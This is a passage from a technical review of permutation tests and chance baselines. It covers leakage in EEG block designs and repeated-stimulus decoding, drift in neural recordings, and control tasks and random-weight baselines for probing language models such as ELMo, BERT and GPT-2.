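Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that a permutation test can still use a biased accuracy if every permutation has the same bias, because the usual ranking argument then applies to the biased scores. In their simulations, the false positive rate stayed below the intended 5% for every test.

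Ordinary leave-one-out meets this condition if the labels are exchangeable and the researcher reruns the whole analysis for each shuffle. Shuffling keeps the same number of positives and negatives, so the training mean moves against the held-out label in the same way every time. The condition fails if the shuffle breaks a rule that the real labels follow, as with counterbalanced runs, or comes after the step that causes the bias, as with the averaged button presses. It also failed in Alve's early analysis because the folds were fixed.

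Even a valid permutation test does not justify comparing an AUROC with 0.5. For logistic regression, Austin and colleagues found a null mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.13. An AUROC of 0.50 is about two standard deviations above that mean and may be evidence of an effect, even though it would look like a failure to find anything. An AUROC of 0.10, which would look like a strong reversed signal, is only one standard deviation below the mean. Parker and colleagues saw AUROCs on shuffled breast cancer data low enough to be mistaken for a genuine signal.

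A valid test can also have very little power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Kohavi's majority classifier is the extreme case. It scores 0% on the real labels and on every shuffle, so the *p*-value is always 1.

The same can happen to a probe that works. Suppose a heavily regularised probe is tested on 50 examples of each class, and its features move each prediction away from the training mean by at most 0.004, always in the right direction. The highest prediction for a positive is then 0.495 + 0.004 = 0.499, and the lowest for a negative is 0.505 − 0.004 = 0.501. Every positive ranks below every negative, so the AUROC is 0 even though the features separate the classes perfectly. Shuffled labels also give 0 if the predictions move as little, so the permutation test gives no significant result. With rebalancing, the same probe would have an AUROC of 1.

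Austin and colleagues saw this in the immunotherapy data. Under strong regularisation, leave-one-out gave AUROCs of 0, while rebalanced leave-one-out gave some of its best results.

Ties reduce power in less extreme cases too. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that accuracy on 40 examples can take only about 40 different values. If a bias pushes most null scores towards 0 or 1, even fewer values remain, and a real improvement may be too small to reach the next one.

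### Subtracting the null mean or repairing the procedure

A researcher with an off-centre null could subtract its mean from the real score and add 0.5. This does not change the *p*-value, because the real score and all the null scores move by the same amount and keep their order. It therefore cannot restore lost power, and changes only the reported effect size, often making it wrong.

Shuffling the labels measures the bias when there is no signal, and Parker and colleagues show that the bias shrinks as the signal grows. If the null mean is 0.23 and the real AUROC is 0.80, the correction adds 0.27 and gives an impossible 1.07. For the heavily regularised probe above, both the real score and the null mean are 0, so the corrected AUROC is 0.50 when it should be 1. In the counterbalanced experiment, free shuffling gives a null mean of 50%, so the correction leaves the false score of 0% unchanged.

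When the cause of the bias is known, it is better to repair the procedure. Possible repairs are rebalanced leave-one-out, folds that divide the classes exactly, an AUROC computed within each fold and then averaged, or test sets that keep the design counterbalanced. Shuffling the labels again after the repair shows whether the null mean has moved to the expected score. Parker and colleagues also recommend this check. The shuffles must follow the same rules as the real design, or the check may pass when it should fail. If no repair is possible, a permutation test with the same bias still gives a valid *p*-value, and the null mean should be reported beside the real score.

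Some below-chance scores come from the data themselves. Görgen and colleagues mention *antilearning*, in which many classifiers score below chance on certain data sets, whatever the experimental design or type of cross-validation. In a small example, four points sit at the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label. The two corners nearest each point have the other label, so a nearest-neighbour classifier gets all four points wrong with leave-one-out. Rebalancing would remove one of those two neighbours, but the other would still be closer than the opposite corner, so accuracy would stay at 0%.

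## EEG trials that cannot be shuffled freely

A null distribution centred on the expected score can still give the wrong chance floor. Shuffling the labels of the watermelon recordings segment by segment would have produced null scores near theoretical chance. This would have hidden the decoder's shortcut of identifying which stretch of recording a segment came from and outputting that stretch's label. The same can happen when trials that share a picture or a person also share a label.

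*Temporal autocorrelation* is the resemblance between signals recorded close together in time. In people, it comes from slow changes in posture, alertness and electrode contact. It is the central issue in a dispute over whether EEG can show what kind of object a person is looking at.

### Forty classes in forty blocks

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was seeing, with 82.9% accuracy compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six people each looked at 2,000 photographs. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in one continuous block, with ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. Xu and colleagues later copied this block design using watermelons instead of people. No photograph was in both the training and test sets, but every test trial came from a block that also supplied training trials.

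The test set had about 1,200 trials. Shuffling the labels trial by trial would have given null scores near 2.5%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the real score would have been more than 170 standard deviations above the null mean.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Training on the test set?* that the network was recognising blocks. When they ran the released code on the released data, the network scored 93.7%. When they gave it only one millisecond of EEG from a random moment in each trial, it still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a decoder that relied on that response should have done much worse.

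They then recorded one person looking at the same photographs twice, once with each class in its own block and once with the classes intermixed. The intermixed recording also had 40 blocks of 50 photographs. For a further control, they gave each of these mixed blocks its own arbitrary label, regardless of the photographs in it. These are the accuracies without filtering:

| Recording | Labels | Original type of network | Linear classifier | Convolutional network |
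|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block | True classes | 63.1% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Classes intermixed | True classes | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Classes intermixed | Arbitrary, one per block | 76.7% | 100.0% | 95.4% |

The arbitrary labels are the null control the original experiment needed. Like the real labels, they are constant within a block, but they are unrelated to what the person saw. The linear classifier scored 100% on them, so its 100% on the true classes is not evidence that it could decode object classes.

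Li and colleagues ran two more tests on the original data. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, five types of classifier scored between 2.7% and 3.4%. These low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because EEG differs between people and a decoder that has learned something real can still fail on a new person. When Li and colleagues filtered out slow changes, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to between 30% and 32%.

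The published version of the paper, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, covers six people, who all showed the same broad pattern. One of them completed the design with one class per block three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. Decoders trained on one run and tested on another did far worse than decoders trained and tested within a run. They stayed above chance only if the order was the same and the data were unfiltered. A drift that repeats in every session would explain this, because each class falls at the same point in the drift only when the order stays the same.

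### The reply from the original researchers

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues concede that slow drift inflated the original result because they had mistakenly used unfiltered recordings. With only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and a newer one 48.8%. They think drift is unlikely to affect such fast activity.

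The strength of fast activity can still vary slowly, for instance as scalp muscles tense and relax. Li and colleagues also tried the arbitrary block labels on data filtered to 14–71 Hz, and their convolutional network still scored 47.7%.

Palazzo and colleagues offer a second argument based on the blank screens between blocks. If the network relied on drift, it should assign the EEG from a blank screen to the class shown just before or just after it. Random guessing would pick one of those two classes 5% of the time, and their networks did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time. This suggests little drift, but the test would miss any block-specific signal that depends partly on looking at pictures.

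They also recorded their own intermixed version. With all participants' data pooled, accuracy was at chance on the true classes (2.1% to 3.0%) and between 5.1% and 11.4% on arbitrary block labels. When they analyzed each person's data separately, the convolutional network scored 19.6% on the arbitrary labels and 33.5% on the true classes of the original experiment. Li and colleagues had found almost no gap, with averages of 53.3% and 53.4%.

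Palazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the other group's sessions, which lasted more than 23 minutes without a reported break. They argue that inattentive participants would produce little response to the pictures, leaving mostly drift for a classifier to use. They also think that pooling data from several people makes drift less useful, because drift differs from person to person. But when they added artificial drift to their own data, several networks still used it after pooling.

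The 14-point gap in their data may reflect a response to the pictures, but it is a gap between two different recordings. The original experiment had four short sessions with breaks, while the intermixed one had a single session and half as many pictures. Differences between sessions could have made the original blocks easier to recognise.

Neither group could decode the classes from intermixed trials. Palazzo and colleagues think random order weakens the brain's response to each picture. Xu and colleagues cite others who defend blocks because people respond faster and more consistently in them. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Li, tested whether more data would help. They showed one person 1,000 pictures from each of the 40 classes in random order, 20 times as many as before. Accuracy was only slightly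 above chance, though the difference was statistically significant.

Both sides therefore agree that drift inflated the 82.9%. The 48.8% after filtering could include some real information about objects, but nobody can use the original data to check this within a person, because each person saw each class in only one block. An experiment with several short blocks per class would keep the advantages of blocks and let researchers hold out whole blocks.

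### Leaks of different sizes

The accuracy a decoder gains from shared blocks varies widely. *CoupleFlow* (2026) deals with EEG decoders that identify which of two speakers a listener is attending to. The attended side stays the same throughout a trial, so a decoder can get the answer right by recognising the trial. Putting windows from the same trial in both the training and test sets raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. Holding out whole trials but letting the same stories appear in both sets raised it by at most two points.

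*fNIRSAtlas* (2026) found a much smaller effect in functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Across 23 tasks, replacing random splits with continuous blocks of trials lowered mean accuracy from 59.9% to 58.6%. Accuracy fell in 16 tasks, but the overall difference was not significant (*p* = 0.068). In some tasks the balance of classes varied between sessions, which holding out blocks does not correct.

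A decoder's errors can also reveal a leak. In one EEG data set, people wrote each letter of the alphabet in a separate block. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that a decoder's errors were concentrated between neighbours in the alphabet, such as *f* and *g*, and not only between letters with similar strokes. If the letters were recorded in alphabetical order, the decoder may have been using differences in the EEG related to when each letter was recorded.

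### Categories without meaning

Random order does not solve the problem if the same pictures appear many times. Kaneshiro and colleagues (2015) showed ten people 72 images from six categories, such as human faces and animal bodies. Each person saw every image 72 times in random order, giving 5,184 trials per person. Most later studies of these data split the trials at random, so the training and test sets contained responses to the same images. A decoder could learn the response to one particular face without learning anything that faces have in common.

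Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, tested this with meaningless labels. They divided the images into 12 new categories, each containing one image from each of the six original categories, so each had one human face, one animal body and so on. All 72 responses to an image shared the same new label. Balancing the categories matters because a purely random group could by chance contain several faces, and a decoder might legitimately tell it apart from a group of vegetables.

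They trained six types of classifier on each person's data, with responses to every image in both the training and test sets. Guessing among 12 categories would be right 8.3% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 10.7%, and the best neural network scored 16.7%. On a second data set, they divided 115 images into five meaningless categories of 23. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, but accuracy ranged from 22.1% to 30.6%. Even with 23 images in each category, the classifiers could learn enough about individual images to beat chance.

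Shuffling the labels trial by trial would have given the 72 responses to one image about six of each of the 12 labels. Recognising the image would no longer have helped predict the label, and accuracy would have been close to the 8.3% expected by chance. The meaningless categories instead keep each image tied to one label but remove the link between labels and types of object, so the score shows how accurate a classifier can be by recognising images alone.

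These scores are not a chance floor for the original six categories, because the number of classes is different. To get that floor, a researcher would randomly assign the six original labels to the 72 images, 12 images per label, and rerun the analysis many times.

The same researchers measured the effect on real categories in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025). They tested each trained model on new responses to images from its training set and on responses to images outside that set. With meaningless categories, the 14 models scored between 9.9% and 19.5% on the training images and between 8.2% and 8.8% on the others, so holding out whole images removed the leak.

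With the real categories, accuracy fell but stayed well above the 16.7% expected from guessing:

| Model | Familiar images | New images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model from the original study | 39.8% | 35.4% | 4.5 |
| Best later network | 51.3% | 43.3% | 7.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 25.5% | 24.1% | 1.4 |

EEG does carry some information about these categories, but published accuracies overstate it. Of 19 papers that used the data, 18 appear to have the problem, and the other does not describe its test in enough detail to tell. Kilgallen and colleagues write that the later papers' gains over the original study seem to vanish once the leak is removed, but in their own results the best later network still beats the original linear model by eight points on new images, compared with 11 points on familiar images.

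### Permuting at the level of the label

Labels should be permuted at the level at which the experiment assigned them. Suppose trial *i* belongs to group *g*(*i*), which could be a block, an image or a person, and every trial in a group has the same label, *c*(*g*(*i*)). The null labels are then

*y*\*<sub>*i*</sub> = *c*(π(*g*(*i*))),

where π is a random permutation of the groups. Trials in the same group still share a label, so a decoder that merely recognises groups can do as well on the null labels as on the real ones.

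| What the label describes | What carries the label | What to permute |
|---|---|---|
| Category of an image shown many times | Image | Labels of whole images |
| Speaker attended to throughout a trial | Trial | Labels of whole trials, not of windows cut from them |
| Diagnosis | Person | Labels of whole people |
| Seizure or no seizure | Stretch of time in one patient | Labels within each patient |

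Choosing the wrong level also causes false positives outside decoding. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) examines a permutation test for whether groups of samples differ across many measurements. In simulations with no effect and labels that were constant within a block, the ordinary test gave too many false positives. Permuting the labels between whole blocks restored the correct distribution of *p*-values and could still detect real effects.

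Sometimes even participants are not exchangeable. Alve notes that if they come from different sites or families, the labels should be permuted only within each site or family. If one hospital supplied most of the patients with a particular diagnosis, for example, diagnosis would be linked to recording equipment, and an unrestricted shuffle would destroy that link. Differences between recording sources can be easy to detect. Zare found that linear probes on five pretrained EEG networks perfectly identified which of two data sets a recording came from.

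Permuting whole blocks does not work for every experiment. If one person sees each of the 40 classes in its own block, permuting the blocks only renames the classes. Accuracy stays the same, apart from random variation in training, and the *p*-value is about 1. Researchers cannot separate the effect of the class from the effect of the block with these data, however many times they shuffle the labels.

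### Two levels of permutation in clinical EEG

Zare tested REVE against two nulls that permute labels at different levels. For seizure detection, Zare shuffled the labels of four-second segments within each patient, which preserved the proportion of seizure segments for each patient. The 100 shuffles gave an AUROC of 0.502 ± 0.010, and none reached the 0.793 obtained with the true labels, so *p* was 0.0099.

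Zare permuted the diagnoses between participants to test a classifier trained to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. The real AUROC of 0.670 was not significant against that null (0.517 ± 0.106, *p* = 0.099), even though it was well above 0.5.

The difference in spread comes mainly from the number of labels. If *a* positive and *b* negative examples receive independent scores unrelated to their labels, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

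√( (*a* + *b* + 1) / (12*ab*) ).

The dementia comparison had 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 23 with frontotemporal dementia, so the formula gives a spread of 0.078. The seizure task had 2,428 seizure segments and 7,284 others, so the formula gives 0.007. Both measured spreads are somewhat larger, as expected with cross-validation, but the formula explains most of the difference between the two tasks.

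With a spread of 0.106, an AUROC must reach about 0.69 to be significant at 0.05. The test therefore could not have confirmed a modest real difference, and the nonsignificant result does not rule one out. Longer recordings from the same people would add no diagnoses to permute. Four times as many people would roughly halve the spread, putting an AUROC of 0.670 about three spreads above 0.5.

Permuting segments instead of whole participants would have made the evidence look far stronger. Zare also tested BIOT, another of the five pretrained networks, on this comparison, and it reached an AUROC of 0.687 on 11,267 separate segments from the 59 people. Permuting whole participants gave a null with a spread of 0.090, so the score was about two spreads above the mean (*p* = 0.0198). If the segments had been independent, the formula would have given a spread of about 0.006, and the same score would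 have seemed more than 30 spreads above chance.

The seizure null may be too narrow, because a seizure lasts for several consecutive segments and shuffling single segments breaks up these runs. The conclusion probably still holds, since the null's spread would have to be almost 18 times as large before 0.793 stopped being significant at 0.05.

A significant permutation test does not show that pretraining contributed to a score. Zare's runs with random weights address that question for the dementia tasks as well as for seizures:

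| Task and network | Pretrained AUROC | *p* from permuted labels | AUROC with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures, REVE | 0.793 | 0.0099 | 0.691 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.836 | 0.0099 | 0.835 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.0198 | 0.633 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE, by segment | 0.767 | Not tested | 0.574 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE, by participant | 0.670 | 0.0990 | Not tested |

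BIOT's score for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls was clearly related to the diagnoses, but an untrained copy did just as well. For distinguishing the two dementias, pretraining appears to add 19 points to REVE's segment score, but the only permutation test of REVE on this comparison used participant averages and was not significant. REVE's segment score was also 9.6 points higher than that of simple hand-designed features, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 23.4 points. Zare concludes that the results do not support a general claim that these networks transfer information about disease between clinical populations.

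### Slow drift and the value of an action

Drift can create false effects even when the variable of interest changes gradually and has no blocks or classes. Many neuroscientists believe that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, encode *action values*, the rewards that an animal expects from each available action. They estimate these values from the animal's choices and rewards. In a common model, the value *Q* of the chosen action changes after each trial to

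*Q* + α(*R* − *Q*),

where *R* is the reward just received and α is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, each reward moves the value only a tenth of the way, so values change slowly over many trials. Researchers then test whether a neuron's spike count in each trial is related to exactly one of the action values.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this test to simulated neurons whose activity was unrelated to the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and drifted by a small random amount on every trial. They paired these neurons at random with simulated sessions in which a learner chose between two actions. The test classified 42% of the 20,000 drifting neurons as action-value neurons. It also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value.

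Without drift, slightly fewer than 10% of unrelated neurons passed, as expected from two tests at 0.05. More passed with drift because both series change slowly. Over a few hundred trials, each may rise and fall only a few times, and two such curves often correlate by chance. The standard test treats every trial as independent, so it underestimates how large a chance correlation can be.

Shuffling the spike counts among trials would make the same mistake, because the shuffled counts would no longer drift. A better null compares the neuron's activity with action values from other sessions, which change just as slowly but cannot have influenced that neuron. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a 2021 response defending the existence of these signals, describes this test and agrees that slow changes in both neural activity and action values make the question difficult.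 The order of rewards should differ between sessions, because otherwise the values from other sessions resemble the real ones and the test may miss a true effect.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also applied a corrected analysis to recordings from the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, and found no evidence of the action-value neurons that earlier analyses had reported in the same recordings. They conclude that researchers still need to test for such neurons with methods that allow for drift, not that the neurons are absent.

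With only one session, a researcher can shift one series in time, as in *Brain-to-text*. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats this as a permutation test restricted to circular shifts, in which values pushed off the end return at the beginning. Every value keeps its neighbours except where the original end meets the original beginning. That join can be a problem for a neuron whose firing rate rises throughout the session, because it creates a sudden drop that the recording didn't have.

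## Random word labels and random weights in language models

Kilgallen and colleagues gave each picture a meaningless label, shared by all responses to that picture, and their decoders beat chance just by recognising the pictures. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) had already introduced a similar control for language models, using words instead of pictures, along with a measure called selectivity.

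Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe trained to label parts of speech could therefore learn to identify individual words and output the label each one had in training. It would do well on new sentences, which consist mostly of words seen in training, even if the activations encoded each word's identity but no other information about grammar.

### One random label for each word

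Hewitt and Liang's *control task* relies on the linguistic distinction between a *type*, which is a word as a vocabulary entry, and a *token*, which is one occurrence of that word in a text.

1. For each word type *v*, draw a label *C*(*v*) at random from the 45 part-of-speech tags, giving each tag the same probability as its share of the real tags.
2. Give that label to every token of the type, in training and test sentences alike.
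3. Train a new probe on these labels and score it on the test sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags to get the selectivity.

The labels mean nothing, so a probe can only learn them word by word. If a share *s* of the test tokens belong to types that occur in the training text, and the probe guesses the others correctly at a rate *c*, the highest accuracy it can expect is

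*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

With *s* = 0.97 and *c* = 0.10, for example, that is 97.3%.

An ordinary shuffle would label each token separately, so recognising a word would not help, and no probe could be expected to do better than always giving the most common tag. A probe is meant to score well above that on the control task, so it would be a mistake to run a centring test against 1/45, or against 0.5 in a task with two labels. A control accuracy near guessing would mean that the probe could hardly memorise words from these activations.

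Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding for each word and two further layers that add context. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences. The last two probes in the table compress the activations into ten numbers before predicting a tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Random word labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
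| Linear, squeezed to ten numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of ten units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The control shows that the 1,000-unit probe can memorise arbitrary labels for most words, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not help here, leaving the larger probe with a selectivity of 4.1.

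The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger one often tagged singular names ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them. If so, some of its tags reflect rules the probe learned rather than a distinction encoded in ELMo's representations.

On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the more accurate probe was less selective. In the control task, each word type always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, while a simpler probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax, so selectivity alone isn't enough to choose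 between them.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity seems to be easier to read from the first layer, which may explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

### What selectivity depends on

A layer can hold a lot of information and still have low selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the experiment and included ELMo's embeddings, which represent each word without its sentence. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control, so selectivity was negative even though the embeddings hold a lot of information about parts of speech. The control was easier because its labels depend only on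 the word, while some real tags depend on the sentence.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a control task is not much like the real tagging task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best possible model for the control just memorises each word's label and gives unknown words the most frequent one.

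The mismatch also rules out a *p*-value. Real tags vary within a word type, unlike control labels, so the control procedure could never have produced the real tags. Selectivity describes how much easier the real labels are to learn than arbitrary ones, and it has no 5% threshold.

Selectivity also depends on the probe's size and training. Voita and Titov tried ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the embeddings, eight did better on the control than on the real tags, so even the sign of the selectivity depended on the probe.

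Selectivity also depends on the amount of training. Hewitt and Liang could raise it on parts of speech by training on fewer sentences, which they take as a sign that the real tags need fewer examples than the control. A simpler cause also contributes: a smaller training text contains fewer of the test words, which lowers the control's ceiling. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) trains the control for as many updates as the real task needed. This is fair in one sense, but if memorising takes longer, the control stops early and selectivity rises. The problem may be small, since Hewitt and Liang found that early stopping had little effect on parts of speech.

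Their paper already contains a reply to the criticism. They treat accuracy as depending on both the activations and the probe, and they recommend using selectivity to choose the probe. On that view, a measure of how easily a probe memorises should change with the probe's size. This dependence becomes a problem when someone reports selectivity as a property of the network alone, or compares two layers using different probes or stopping rules for each.

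Voita and Titov answer that even a well-chosen probe may not separate the two layers of ELMo. With the probe that Hewitt and Liang tuned, the layers scored 97.3% and 97.0% on the real tags. In Voita and Titov's own runs, the ranking of the layers changed with the random seed.

They propose to measure the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the first few labels without any model, at log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. They retrain after every block until Bob has all *n* labels. The total, called the *description length*, is

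*L* = *t*<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *K* − Σ<sub>*i* = 1 to *S* − 1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*(labels *t<sub>i</sub>* + 1 to *t*<sub>*i*+1</sub> | their activations),

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probe trained on those labels and *S* is the number of blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the message long, even if its final accuracy is high. Sending the tags with no probe at all would take about 5,100 kilobits.

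| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the control had higher accuracy than the real tags, but its message was 1.7 times as long. The real tags had the shorter message with all ten probes, and the ranking of the layers did not change with the seed. Description length is therefore a steadier measure than a difference in accuracy. It still needs a control for comparison, because a length such as 173 kilobits is hard to interpret alone.

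*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues), a benchmark built on a review of 274 probing studies, uses both control tasks and description length to check its probes.

Researchers have also adapted control tasks to test whether probes memorise things other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives each position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that position still predicts success as well as before but nothing else does. Selectivity against this second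 control averaged 0.284 AUROC on one language model and 0.263 on another, and it was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis. The probes therefore found differences between activations from the same position.

Leung and Jiang have both since used "selectivity" more loosely, to mean the gap between performance on real labels and on shuffled ones. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they don't assign each word a fixed label, so their figures are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's.

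### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

Whereas a control task changes the labels and keeps the trained network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues released in December 2025 and later revised, keeps the labels and applies the probe to networks with the same architecture but random weights. The probe's results on many such networks form a null distribution, and the *p*-value comes from the usual formula, with random networks in place of shuffles. The first version used 20 random networks per experiment, and the revised version used 100.

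In the first experiment, Méloux and colleagues averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews and trained a linear probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The trained network did much better than guessing at every layer, but they could not statistically distinguish it from the random networks at any layer. Its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, so the result is better read as a lack of evidence at this sample size than as proof that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

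In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers significantly outperformed the random networks. Their advantage over the random networks was also much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always gives the most common tag.

In their third experiment, Méloux and colleagues repeated part of a well-known study of whether language models represent geography. They used a linear regression as the probe, predicting a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name in Pythia-160m, a small language model. They scored the probe by *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation it explains. A probe that always predicts the average location scores 0. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them.

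The embeddings alone gave an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered *R*<sup>2</sup> to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap reached about 25 standard deviations of the null (*Z* ≈ 25).

A *Z* of 25 is strong evidence of a difference but a poor measure of its size. Random networks probed on the same place names may all score nearly alike, which would make the null distribution very narrow. If its standard deviation were 0.002, a *Z* of 25 would correspond to a gain of only 0.05 in *R*<sup>2</sup>.

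### Why random networks score above guessing

A random network has no knowledge of language, but it still receives the words. Each word has its own embedding, and even a random embedding is the same each time the word appears. For a sentence of *T* words with embeddings *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>T</sub>*, a linear probe with weights *w* computes

*w* · (*e*<sub>1</sub> + … + *e<sub>T</sub>*) / *T* = (*w* · *e*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w* · *e<sub>T</sub>*) / *T*.

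The right-hand side is an average of one score per word. BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The probe can therefore set the scores of many common words almost independently. It can learn from the training reviews that "terrible" is bad and "wonderful" is good, and apply those scores to new reviews.

Random layers do not erase this information. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the embedding remains part of the activation, and different words mostly stay distinguishable.

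In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used control tasks on both trained and random networks. They probed GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, for 48 part-of-speech tags. They also tried a method without a separate probe, training a set of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag.

| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random word labels | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random word labels |
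|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Trained prompt | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Always the most common label | 12.58% | 6.58% | 12.58% | 6.58% |

The linear probe scored 38.84% on the random network, three times the score from always giving the most common tag. But it scored 35.76% when every word had an arbitrary label, so memorising words can explain nearly all of its success with the real tags. On the trained network, the gap between the scores for real tags and arbitrary labels was 41 points.

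Random layers can also add information that the embeddings lack. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. They then ran several tasks in which the probe saw only the activations for the relevant word or phrase.

| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
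| Type of phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Relation in meaning between two nouns | 55.8% | 69.1% | 75.2% |

For grammatical relations, random layers accounted for 9.4 of the 13.1 points that separate the trained layer from the embeddings. Even with random weights, a layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each activation, and the probe can learn to use the mixture. For types of phrase, random mixing added almost nothing, and most of the improvement came from training. In the geography experiment, the random layers made the probe perform worse, presumably because the embeddings of a place name already contained most of the information it could use.

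Other methods show similar effects. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for single dimensions of a network that respond to particular features of words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three trained language models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and random copies scored 0.60 to 0.68. The study attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections. Its threshold of 0.75 excluded all 175 features in two of the random copies and all but 11 in the third.

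Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features that people can hopefully interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) found that common automatic scores for these features were much the same for trained and random networks. They recommend random baselines as a routine check.

### Is a random network an empty null?

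A critic could object that a random network differs from the dead salmon as a control. Every active voxel in the salmon was a false positive, but the activations of a random BERT do contain information about sentiment, because they preserve information about the words of the review. A probe that detects this information is correct, and more data would strengthen the finding.

Méloux and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is how much the trained network outscores the random ones. Someone who probes BERT for sentiment usually wants to learn what training did to the network, and a score that any untrained copy can match doesn't show that. It is then an advantage that the null contains information about the words, because subtracting its score removes the contribution of the input itself.

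The reply holds for claims about learning. But the score on a random network is not a false positive for the narrower claim that the activations carry information about the label, because that claim is true of the random network too, though uninteresting.

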